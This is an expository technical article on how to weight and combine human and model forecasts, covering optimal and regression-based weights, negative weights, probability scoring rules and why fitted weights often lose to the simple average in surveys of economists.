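# Fitting weights to combine human and model forecasts, and letting the weights depend on the situation

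## How a weighted combination of forecasts works

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity or event into one, usually by taking a weighted average. The source of a forecast can be a person, a crowd, a market, a statistical model or a language model. Each source has a combination weight, which multiplies its forecast before the forecasts are added together. If a sales team expects 100 orders and a statistical model expects 120, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a combined forecast of 105. The equal-weight average, which gives every source the same weight, would be 110. It can be computed without a record of past accuracy, whereas fitted weights have to be estimated from past forecasts and their outcomes.

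Weights usually sum to one, so that if every source is right on average, the combination is too. Convex weights sum to one and are never negative, which keeps the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. Signed weights also sum to one but can be negative, so the combined forecast can fall outside that range.

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who observed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) goes back further, to Laplace, who derived a formula for combining two estimates but judged it unusable because the distribution of the errors was unknown. The modern theory dates from 1969, when Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline traffic and worked out how to set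 the weights from past errors.

### Why a weaker source can improve a stronger one

Granger (2001), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, a reprint of the 1969 paper with Bates, calls the common practice of choosing the better of two forecasts and discarding the other unwise when the aim is accuracy, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use variables that the other forecast leaves out, or it may assume a different relationship between the variables. A different assumed relationship does not always make the combination more accurate than the better forecast alone.

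*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the monthly errors of two statistical forecasts of airline passenger miles flown in 1953, one made by exponential smoothing and the other by the Box-Jenkins method. Their mean squared errors were 196 and 188, while that of their equal-weight average was 150. In July one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. In November both forecasts were 12 too high, so the average was also 12 too high.

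A short identity accounts for both months. Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the two forecasts, $e_1$ and $e_2$ for their errors (outcome minus forecast), and $w$ for the weight on the first. Then in every single case

$$(\text{combined error})^2 = w\,e_1^2 + (1-w)\,e_2^2 - w(1-w)(f_1 - f_2)^2 .$$

The first two terms are the weighted average of the sources' squared errors. The last term subtracts an amount that depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. For July, the average squared error is 338 and the forecasts are 34 apart. Subtracting a quarter of 34 squared, or 289, leaves 49, which is 7 squared. Adding a weaker source raises the average squared error, but it still improves the combination if the two sources disagree enough for the last term to subtract more than that increase.

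Combining people with models is attractive because they have different strengths. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, point out that economists who answer a survey can allow immediately for a policy change that a government has announced, while a model fitted to past data takes time to adjust. In stable periods, though, the model may summarise the available information more efficiently. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends combining methods that differ substantially and draw on different sources of information. Across 14 US economic variables, however, Aiolfi and colleagues found that adding survey forecasts to model forecasts mostly improved on the models but did not systematically improve on the surveys alone.

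### The best weight for two sources

Bates and Granger's formula takes only a few lines to derive. SMU's *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of course notes from Southern Methodist University, does it for a company that has one sales forecast from its econometricians and another from its regional sales managers. Suppose that both sources are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many cases. Let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the variances of the errors, which for an unbiased source are simply its mean squared errors. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors and $c = \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$ their covariance. The combined error is $w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$, and its variance is

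$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)c .$$

As a function of $w$ this is a parabola that opens upwards, so its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

$$2w\sigma_1^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_2^2 + 2(1-2w)c = 0 .$$

Solving for $w$ gives the best weight, and putting that weight back into $V$ gives the variance it achieves:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - c}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c}, \qquad V(w^*) = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c} .$$

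The combination with the best weight is never worse than the better source, because using that source alone ($w = 1$ or $w = 0$) is one of the options. If the two sources are equally accurate, the best weight is one half whatever their correlation.

In this example, a human forecaster's errors have a variance of 4, a model's have a variance of 9, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The standard deviations are 2 and 3, so the covariance is 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 1.8. The best weight on the human is (9 − 1.8) / (4 + 9 − 3.6) = 7.2 / 9.4, or about 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for the model. The combined variance is about 3.49, roughly an eighth lower than the human's, even though the model's error variance is more than twice the human's. Any human weight between about 0.53 and 1 beats the human alone. Equal weights fall just outside that range, and their variance of 4.15 is slightly worse than the human's.

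The correlation matters as much as the accuracy. With the same two variances, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation of errors | Best human weight | Best model weight | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.97 | 2.35 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 3.49 | 4.15 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 5.25 |
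| 0.9 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 3.11 | 5.95 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to weights inversely proportional to the variances. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan consider this rule a little too aggressive in practice, because most errors are not independent, and lean towards weights inversely proportional to the standard deviations. They are not confident about this, and with two sources a positive correlation moves the optimal weights in the opposite direction, towards the better source. Their rule would give the human a weight of 0.6 here, for a combined variance of 3.74. Inverse-variance weights, which ignore the correlation, would give the human 0.69, for a variance of 3.54, close to the lowest attainable.

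On the airline data, the formula used the twelve pairs of errors to give exponential smoothing a weight of 0.47. Even when tested on those same errors, this weight lowered the mean squared error only from 150.0 to 149.9. The two methods shared the remaining error. Every combined forecast from May to December was too high, so one month's error helped to predict the next. Liu and Vasnev added half of the previous month's combined error to each new forecast, which lowered the mean squared error to 103. This was a larger gain than combining the forecasts had produced, and no choice of weights summing to one could have achieved it.

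### Many sources, and negative weights

With more than two sources, the variances and covariances go into a square table, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each source's error variance stands on the diagonal, and the covariance of each pair stands off it. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $\mathbf{1}$ a list of ones, the combined variance is $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma\mathbf{w}$. The weights that minimise it while summing to one are

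$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}} .$$

The weights are proportional to the inverse covariance matrix times a vector of ones, and the denominator rescales them to sum to one. For the human and the model, this product has entries in the ratio 7.2 to 2.2, which again gives weights of 0.77 and 0.23. The formula assumes that the sources are unbiased. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) replaces the covariances with average products of the raw errors, so a bias that several sources share also counts as shared error.

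At the best weights, every source's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one source had a lower covariance than the rest, moving a little weight to it would reduce the combined variance. The formula therefore splits weight between near-copies. For instance, if a second model is added to the example, also with variance 9, and its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first model's and 0.3 with the human's, each model gets a weight of about 0.12. Together they have roughly the share that the first model had alone, and the combined variance falls only from 3.49 to 3.46. The equal-weight average gives the two models two thirds of the total weight, and its variance rises from 4.15 to 5.04.

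Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, show that the weaker of two sources gets a negative weight once the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. In the example that ratio is 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the model's errors behave like the human's errors plus unrelated noise, so the model's forecast adds no information to the human's and its weight is zero. Above 2/3, the model tends to miss in the same direction as the human, but by more. If the human then forecasts 50 and the model 56, both are most likely too high, and the weights for a correlation of 0.9 give a combined forecast of about 46. The model's forecast still affects the result, because the gap between the two forecasts indicates the direction and size of the correction. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which uses the same formula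 to combine physical measurements, also notes that a measurement with a negative weight is still used.

In practice, such weights are very sensitive to the correlation. A rise in the correlation from 0.25 to 0.35 moves the best human weight from 0.75 to 0.78, while a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 moves it from 1.39 to 2.06. Forecasters can only estimate the correlation from past cases, and those estimates contain error, so they usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this often helps, although zero is an arbitrary limit and a different one can do better.

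### Finding the same weights by regression

In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan showed that an ordinary regression of outcomes on forecasts yields the weights directly. Write $y$ for the outcome and require the weights to sum to one:

$$y = w f_1 + (1-w) f_2 + \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y - f_2 = w(f_1 - f_2) + \varepsilon .$$

The left side of the second equation is the error $e_2$, and the difference $f_1 - f_2$ equals $e_2 - e_1$. The least-squares estimate of $w$ over past cases is therefore

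$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum e_2(e_2 - e_1)}{\sum (e_2 - e_1)^2} ,$$

which is Bates and Granger's formula with sample averages in place of the true variances and covariance.

Regression also makes it easy to relax the restrictions. One can drop the requirement that the weights sum to one, and one can add an intercept, a constant that corrects for sources that are too high or too low on average. Granger and Ramanathan concluded that the best method does both. Clemen records objections to this advice based on theory, real data and simulations, and each relaxed restriction adds a number to estimate. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution about dropping the sum requirement. If the weights do not sum to one, part of the outcome enters the combined error, so when the outcome drifts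 in one direction for a while, the errors do too. One can also require the weights to be zero or more, but then no formula gives the answer and a computer must search for it.

Fomby (2016), in *Exercise 11 Key*, fits both versions to 16 quarters of hog prices, from 1976 to 1979, combining forecasts from an econometric model and an ARIMA model (one that extrapolates a series from its own past). When the weights must sum to one and there is no intercept, the econometric model gets 0.158 and the ARIMA model 0.842. The free regression gives weights of 0.255 and 0.661, with an intercept of 2.889. The econometric model's forecasts were about 2.1 too high on average over those quarters, and only the free regression can correct for that.

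The next eight quarters provide an out-of-sample test, meaning one on cases not used to fit the weights. Such a test is necessary because regression weights can never have a larger squared error than equal weights on the cases used for fitting, since equal weights were among the candidates. Out of sample, the mean squared error was 29.2 for the free regression, 29.8 for the restricted regression, 30.6 for the ARIMA model alone, 31.0 for the equal-weight average and 40.3 for the econometric model alone. Granger and Ramanathan would predict this order, but eight quarters are weak evidence for it. The third quarter of 1980, when every combination was more than 10 too low, accounts for over two fifths of each combination's total squared error.

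### Scores for probabilities

The same algebra applies to forecasts of an event's probability when they are judged by the Brier score, which is a squared error. The outcome is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Two probabilities for the same event always miss in the same direction, since both are too low if the event happens and too high if it does not. Their errors therefore can't cancel within a single case the way they did for the airline in July. But when the two forecasts differ, their average still scores better than the average of their scores. If a human forecasts 0.6, a model forecasts 0.8 and the event does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.50, while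 their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49.

The log score is the other common measure. In the form where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalising confident mistakes more heavily. When an event does not happen, raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log score, from 2.30 to 4.61. There is no formula like the one above for the weights that minimise the log score, so finding them requires a numerical search.

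Convex weights also have the advantage of keeping combined probabilities between 0 and 1. With the signed weights of 1.64 and −0.64, a human forecast of 0.9 and a model forecast of 0.5 would combine to about 1.15. Recalibration is a separate operation that adjusts stated probabilities to match how often the events happen. If the events that a source puts at 80% occur only 65% of the time, recalibration turns its 80% into 65%. It can be applied to each source before weighting or to the combined forecast afterward. The intercept in Granger and Ramanathan's regression is a simple correction of this kind, so a free regression may improve forecasts more by correcting bias than by finding better weights.

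### One set of weights or several

Everything so far has used one set of weights for all cases. Suppose the questions fall into two equally common types. On the first, the human has an error variance of 4 and the model 9. On the second, these variances are reversed, and the covariance is 1.8 on both. Each source then has an average variance of 6.5 over all questions, so the best common weights are one half each, which gives a combined variance of 4.15. Separate weights would give 0.77 to whichever source is better on each type and reduce the variance to 3.49 on both, a gain that can't be seen from the sources' overall records.

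Situation-indexed weights depend on conditions known when the forecast is made, such as the type of question, the region or the platform. The simplest version fits a separate set of weights for each situation. Radchenko and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the variances, covariance and expected errors in the two-source formula are conditional on the information available at the time, so the weight changes whenever that information does. Other schemes change the weights according to a condition that the forecaster has to infer from the data. Aiolfi and colleagues cite work by Elliott and Timmermann in which the weights on survey and model forecasts switch with a hidden state of the economy.

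The remaining option is to fit a single function to all past cases that computes the weights from measured features of each case. A new case can then receive suitable weights even if no earlier case matched it exactly. Separate sets of weights cannot do this, and each set is fitted to only some of the past cases. A forecaster with 200 past questions in ten categories can fit a common set of weights to all 200, but each separate set to only 20 on average.

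## Surveys of economists: why fitted weights often lose to the plain average

Weights are hard to fit for surveys of economists because there are many forecasters and few past cases. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected quarterly forecasts of growth and other economic variables since 1968. The European Central Bank (ECB) has had a similar survey since 1999. Each survey adds only four cases a year, and forecasters join and leave over time. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, counts 256 people who took part in the US survey at some point after 1980, many of whom had left before others joined. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, kept only forecasters who had missed no more than 25 of the first 48 rounds of the ECB survey, which left 63.

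The repeated finding that simple averages do better than elaborate weights is called the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) traces the name to *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004), which combined forecasts from models, not people. Its quarterly data ran from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they were worse than an autoregressive benchmark, which predicts growth from its own past alone. The combinations often improved on that benchmark, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, depended least on how well each source had done recently.

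It is puzzling that fitted weights often lose to the plain average, because the best weights can never do worse than equal weights, and an ordinary regression can estimate them. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, point out that linear regression generally works very well. Even so, Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts, appears to use the equal-weight average, and the ECB uses it to summarise its own survey.

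In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) used the ECB data to compare the equal-weight average with trimmed means (which leave out the most extreme forecasts), principal components (which condense the panel into a few common movements), weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and Bayesian shrinkage. Only a few of these methods were more accurate than the average out of sample for GDP growth and unemployment, but the evidence for an improvement was stronger for inflation. However, Qian and colleagues report that the gains were hard to detect once the sample included a period of financial crisis.

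Elliott tested fitted weights on US growth forecasts from groups of three forecasters, so that each group needed only two free weights. The test covered all 9,015 groups whose members had at least 15 quarters in common. Elliott fitted each group's weights to the first two thirds of the shared quarters and tested them on the last third. The plain average was more accurate than the fitted weights in more than half of the groups, often by a wide margin. Elliott and Liao repeated the exercise for the 6,648 groups that shared more than 40 quarters, and the average was more accurate in about half. Even with ten years of shared data, then, fitting the weights was no more likely to improve accuracy than to reduce it. One economist can belong to many groups, so the results amount to far fewer independent tests than there are groups.

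### What it costs to fit weights

Estimated weights contain error, and the cost of that error has a simple formula. It is easiest to derive for two sources. Write $V^*$ for the lowest variance that any weight can achieve, and $D = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c$ for the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. The variance of the combination is a parabola in $w$ with its lowest point at $w^*$, so

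$$V(w) = V^* + D\,(w - w^*)^2 .$$

A weight that misses $w^*$ therefore raises the variance by $D$ times the square of the miss. The regression that estimates the weight explains $e_2$ by $e_2 - e_1$. The explanatory variable has variance $D$, and the part that the regression cannot explain is the combined error at the best weight, which has variance $V^*$. With $n$ past cases, the usual formula for the variance of a regression slope gives

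$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w) \approx \frac{V^*}{nD}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E[V(\hat w)] - V^* \approx D \cdot \frac{V^*}{nD} = \frac{V^*}{n} .$$

The $D$ cancels out. If two forecasts are always close together, past cases reveal little about the right weight, but a wrong weight also does little harm. With $K$ sources there are $K-1$ free weights, because the last one follows from the others, and each adds the same amount:

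$$\text{cost of fitting} \approx \frac{K-1}{n}\,V^* .$$

Elliott and Liao use this formula and describe it as the best case for regression. Its multiplier is too low in small samples. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the exact multiplier is $(K-1)/(n-K)$, which grows without limit as the number of sources approaches the number of cases.

This happens with sales forecasts. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, combined forecasts from the top teams in the M5 competition, in which thousands of teams forecast daily sales at Walmart. Among other methods, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights but doesn't require them to sum to one, and fitted it to 21 days of past forecasts for each of 154 sales series. They divided each method's root mean squared error by the typical error of a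 forecast that repeats the previous day's sales. On this measure, the equal-weight average had an error between 0.35 and 0.37 for every number of teams. The regression's error was 0.43 with 5 teams, 0.56 with 10, 0.94 with 15 and 2.31 with 20, when there were almost as many weights as days. With 50 teams it fell to 0.79, because many sets of weights then fit the past almost perfectly and the penalty picks out one with small weights.

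Fitting pays only if it costs less than the best weights would gain over equal weights. For two sources, putting $w = \tfrac12$ into the parabola gives the possible gain, and dividing $V^*$ by that gain gives the number of past cases at which fitting breaks even:

$$V(\tfrac12) - V^* = \frac{(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)^2}{4D}, \qquad n_{\text{break-even}} \approx \frac{4\,\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)^2} .$$

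| Error variances | Correlation | Best weight on the better source | Possible gain | Cases needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.665 | 5 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.196 | 18 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.055 | 60 |
| 4 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 216 |

For the human and the model from the previous section (first row), fitting beats equal weights after about five cases, or about seven with the small-sample multiplier. In the third row, where the two sources are almost equally good, it takes about 60 cases, which is fifteen years of a quarterly survey. The best weight in that row is 0.61, so equal weights miss it by 0.11. With 20 past cases, the fitted weight has a standard error of 0.19, so it usually lands further from the best weight than one half does. At 60 cases, the standard error falls to 0.11, the same amount by which equal weights miss.

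If each situation has its own weights, each needs that many cases. A forecaster who divides the questions in the third row into four types needs about 240 past questions, 60 of each type, before the four sets of fitted weights match equal weights. Each situation needs far fewer cases when the sources differ a lot within it. In the earlier example, the human was better on one type of question and the model on the other. Both types have the variances in the table's first row, so about five cases of each are enough.

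Estimation error became the leading explanation of the puzzle with a 2009 paper by Smith and Wallis. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) restate its main result in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. If the best weight for two sources is exactly one half, fitting the weight can't improve accuracy, and it raises the out-of-sample mean squared error by roughly the average squared gap between the fitted combination and the equal-weight average. Smith and Wallis concluded that this effect was not large but that it explained the puzzle. But in Elliott's shortest records, fifteen shared quarters leave only ten for fitting two free weights, and by the simple formula, estimating them adds 20% to the lowest possible error variance.

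### Why there is so little to gain

Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the possible gains from weighting are small, since an extra 20% would not matter if good weights could halve the error. In the US survey, Elliott found that most pairs of forecasters had similar error variances. Of 1,229 pairs, only one had a negative correlation between their errors. Few had a correlation below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1. The errors are correlated because unexpected events affect all the forecasters at once, and the variances are similar because those who forecast badly are less likely to stay in the panel.

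Shocks that affect every source equally make fitting weights less worthwhile. Suppose an unpredictable shock with a variance of 4 adds equally to the errors of both sources in the table's third row. It cancels out of the difference between the forecasts, so the best weight and the possible gain stay the same. But the lowest achievable variance rises from 3.31 to 7.31, and the break-even point moves from 60 cases to about 132. Better weights can reduce only the part of the error that differs between sources, while the error added by fitting is proportional to the total error variance.

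With more than two sources, equal weights are optimal whenever the sum of a source's variance and its covariances with the others is the same for every source. Many covariance matrices meet this condition, and the possible gain over equal weights is small for any matrix close to one of them. To see how large the gain typically is, Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices for forecasters with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. They gave the common shock and each forecaster's own error a variance of 1. With seven forecasters, the average mean squared error was 1.404 for the optimal weights and 1.427 for equal weights, a difference of under 2%. For weights fitted to 100 past cases, it was 1.495. Even with 200 cases, the error that fitting was expected to add exceeded the possible gain for 90% of the matrices.

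The conclusion depends heavily on ruling out negative best weights. When Elliott and Liao allowed them, the best weights scored 1.313, fitted weights 1.398 and equal weights 1.469, so fitting was clearly worthwhile. Elliott's earlier paper justified the restriction by the good record of averaging in practice, which makes the restriction a weak premise for explaining that record. The survey data support the assumptions about variances and correlations much better than the restriction. Radchenko and colleagues showed that when the correlation between two sources is close to 1, even a slight difference in variance can make the best weight on the weaker one negative. The survey panels may therefore offer large gains, but only with weights that are allowed to be negative, which are the hardest to estimate.

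The even split in Elliott and Liao's survey data is consistent with their account. In the simulations where none of the best weights were negative, the average had a clearly lower expected error than fitted weights but was more accurate in only 50% to 54% of individual comparisons.

Qian and colleagues add that the sources in published studies have usually been screened. Researchers screen their models, and professional economists presumably discard their own worst methods before they answer a survey. The remaining forecasts are similar in quality, so equal weights suit them. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can make the average much worse, so the average may not do as well with less carefully selected sources as it does in surveys. Published results may also make the average look better than it is, since researchers have little reason to draw attention to it when it does badly.

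They also argue that some fitted weights fail because their goal is too ambitious. If one source already uses all the available information, no combination can beat it, and the sensible goal is to match it. Trying to match it adds error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources, while trying to find the best combination adds error that grows almost in proportion to their number when past cases are plentiful. A method that seeks the best combination can therefore lose to the average because there was no better combination to find.

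### Random weights and changing accuracy

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, start from the fact that fitted weights are random, since different past cases would have produced different weights. The textbook formula for the combined variance treats them as fixed numbers. Randomness adds variance, which is the cost derived above, but it can also add bias. The error of a two-source combination is $e_2 + \hat w(e_1 - e_2)$. If both sources are unbiased, its average is

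$$E[e_2 + \hat w(e_1 - e_2)] = \operatorname{Cov}(\hat w,\; e_1 - e_2) .$$

If the new errors are independent of the past errors used to fit $\hat w$, this covariance is zero. If errors persist from one quarter to the next, the covariance may not be zero, and combining two unbiased sources can then produce a biased forecast. Equal weights are constant, so they can't introduce this bias.

The bias requires errors that are lopsided as well as persistent, as when most forecasters miss a recession for several quarters in a row. The least-squares weight depends on squares and products of errors, so it stays the same if every error changes sign. When positive and negative errors are equally likely and equally large, their contributions to the covariance therefore cancel. The bias could add to the error from fitting weights around recessions, but it is less general than the error from the weights'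 variance, which arises in any finite sample.

The formulas so far also assume that variances and correlations stay constant. *Pooling of forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2004) shows that averaging may beat estimated weights when each model is wrong in a different way and the level of the series shifts. Stock and Watson found that a theory in which conditions stay constant could not easily explain the success of methods that ignore recent performance. Fitting the weights only to recent data is the natural response to change, but by the formula above, fitting them to 20 quarters of data adds three times as much error as fitting them to 60.

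Some of the change may come from shifts between calm and volatile periods. Macro Hive's *when can you trust a forecaster*, a summary of a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, reports that some participants in the ECB survey are consistently better in volatile periods and others in calm ones. Weights fitted in calm years would then favour the wrong people in a crisis. Separate weights for calm and volatile periods would solve this in principle. But if the forecasters differed as little as the two sources in the table's third row, fitting the weights for volatile periods would require about 60 volatile quarters, more than half of all the quarters since the survey began.

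Weights are harder to fit when the forecasts' accuracy changes, but the plain average can beat fitted weights even when accuracy is constant. Elliott and Liao held the error variances and correlations constant in their simulations, which favours regression, and the average still did better when they ruled out negative best weights.

### Differences too small to detect

Frazier and colleagues studied the statistical tests that researchers use to compare combinations. They simulated a series that depends on its two previous values and combined two models, each using one of those values. In one version, the best weight was 0.25, well away from the equal weight of 0.5. They fitted the weights on half of each sample and compared them with equal weights on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations, or 250 years of a quarterly survey, the test detected the advantage of the better weights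 less than half the time.

The parabola is nearly flat around the best weight, so a moderate change in the weight hardly alters the expected squared error, while the measured error varies a good deal from sample to sample by chance. Two sets of weights must therefore differ greatly before a test can detect a difference in their accuracy. Frazier and colleagues trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting each model first and the weights afterwards. When they estimated the models and the weights together, the problem disappeared. This solution isn't available for surveys, because whoever combines the answers cannot change how the economists make their forecasts.

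Low statistical power explains why studies so rarely find a significant advantage for fitted weights. It doesn't explain why the plain average often has the lower error, because a test's power doesn't affect the error of either method. Explaining that still requires the error added by estimating the weights. Because power is low, a non-significant result on survey data is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

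### Remedies and how they did on survey data

The oldest remedy, which Bates and Granger suggested in 1969, is to ignore correlations. With 50 forecasters, inverse-variance weights require estimating only 50 variances instead of the 1,275 distinct entries in a full covariance matrix. In 2024, Soule and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps the separate variances but gives every pair of forecasters the same correlation, which adds one number to estimate.

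Su and colleagues tested both on the US survey from 2000 to mid-2025, using forecasts for the current quarter and the next. The table shows the percentage by which each method's error was lower than that of the equal-weight average, averaged over the two horizons. Negative numbers mean the method was worse.

| Method | GDP growth | Change in unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without the most extreme forecasts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
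| Inverse-variance weights | −0.3 | 4.2 | −3.7 |
| Weights with one common correlation | −0.5 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Average of forecasters who improved past averages | −1.1 | −48.3 | −5.0 |
| Ridge regression without limits on the weights | −71.7 | −67.1 | −42.9 |

Ignoring correlations avoids the severe failures of unrestricted regression, but it improved on the plain average for only one of the three variables, unemployment. US unemployment jumped by about nine percentage points in the second quarter of 2020, and squared errors of that size can dominate a mean over 102 quarters. The unemployment column may therefore largely reflect how each method happened to do in one or two quarters. Ridge regression was the most accurate method for the next quarter's change in unemployment, but otherwise the worst for that variable.

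Requiring convex weights is another way to limit the error from fitting weights. Conflitti and colleagues did this for 63 forecasters in the ECB survey, refitting the weights every quarter on the latest five years of data. Ordinary regression has no unique solution here, because there are 62 free weights and only about 20 cases. Convex weights make the problem solvable, and they work like the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. At any one time, only one to six forecasters had any weight for GDP growth, and two to five for inflation, though the selected forecasters could change each quarter. When a forecaster skipped a round, Conflitti and colleagues used that person's most recent forecast, and other ways of filling the gaps made little difference.

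For inflation, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.77, against 0.84 for the ECB's equal-weight average, a gap of seven standard errors. For GDP growth, their error was slightly higher, at 2.80 against 2.76, but chance could easily explain the difference. The survey also asks for probabilities of different outcomes, and Conflitti and colleagues combined those using convex weights chosen for the best log score. The score improved clearly for inflation, from 2.17 to 1.93, and barely for growth, from 2.09 to 2.08. They call the gains rather modest and suggest that the forecasts may be too similar for weights to matter much.

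Shrinkage to equal weights keeps all the forecasters but trusts the fitted weights only in part. For two sources, give a share $a$ to the fitted weight and $1-a$ to one half, so that the weight becomes $a\hat w + (1-a)/2$. Let $G$ be the possible gain and $C$ the cost of fitting. By the parabola, the expected variance above the minimum is

$$a^2 C + (1-a)^2 G, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad a = \frac{G}{G+C} .$$

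At that share the excess is $GC/(G+C)$, which is smaller than both $G$, the excess of equal weights, and $C$, the excess of fitted weights. In the example with variances 4 and 5, 20 past cases give a $C$ of 0.166, three times the $G$ of 0.055. The best share is then one quarter, and the excess falls to 0.041. Shrinkage therefore improves on equal weights by only 0.014, or 0.4% of the total variance. In practice the gain would be smaller still, because $G$ is unknown and must be estimated from the same few cases.

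Blanc and Setzer's method sets the amount of shrinkage by this kind of trade-off between bias and variance. Su and colleagues found that both this method and an older shrinkage method by Diebold and Pauly were less accurate than the weights with one common correlation. Elliott and Liao's simulations, which used random correlations and no negative best weights, agree with the arithmetic. With seven forecasters and 100 past cases, shrinkage scored 1.426 and the equal-weight average scored 1.427.

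Diebold and Shin combined selection with shrinkage, using a penalty that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. On the ECB survey, they found that the best solution in hindsight was to discard most forecasters and average the rest. Elliott and Liao reached a similar rule from theory. Under their assumptions, equal weights do worst when a few forecasters have unrelated errors and the others nearly duplicate one another. The best combination in that case is an equal-weight average of the few with unrelated errors. Their method therefore averages every subset of at least three forecasts and keeps the subset whose average had the lowest past error.

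How well subset averaging works depends on how many forecasts should be dropped. In a simulation with eight forecasters of whom only two were worth keeping, it scored 1.530 (lower is better), against 1.614 for fitted weights and 1.735 for equal weights. A search over subsets has fewer ways to go wrong than a regression, but it sometimes picks the wrong subset, so subset averaging did worse than equal weights (1.214 against 1.156) when seven of the eight were worth keeping. For seven forecasters with random correlations, subset averaging scored 1.464, which was better than fitted weights but worse than the plain average.

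Su and colleagues' own method uses information that all of these leave out, namely how far each forecaster currently stands from the others. It chooses convex weights that minimise

$$f\!\left(\sum_i w_i^2\,(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2\right) + \lambda\,\Phi(\mathbf w) ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is forecaster $i$'s current forecast and $\bar\mu$ the average of all the current forecasts. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the average. The function $f$, either the identity or a logarithm, controls how steeply the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Phi$ grows as the weights move away from a set based on past accuracy, for which Su and colleagues use the weights with one common correlation. A larger $\lambda$ gives more influence to the past.

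In a small example, three economists forecast growth of 2.0%, 2.2% and 3.0%, and weights based on their past records are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These weights give a combined forecast of 2.56%. With the identity function, a squared-distance penalty and $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights become 0.26, 0.47 and 0.27, and the forecast becomes 2.37%. The third economist has the best record but loses almost half of their weight because their forecast is far from the others. This would be a mistake if that economist knew something the others didn't. Su and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the penalty is partly meant to limit it.

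For each quarter of the US survey, they chose $\lambda$ by testing candidate values on the previous eight quarters, and they averaged six versions of the method. The error was lower than that of the equal-weight average by 4.1% for GDP growth, 5.7% for the change in unemployment and 2.5% for inflation, with p-values ranging from 0.08 for growth to 0.005 for inflation. The inflation gain came almost entirely from forecasts of the current quarter, where the error fell by 6%, compared with 0.3% for the next quarter.

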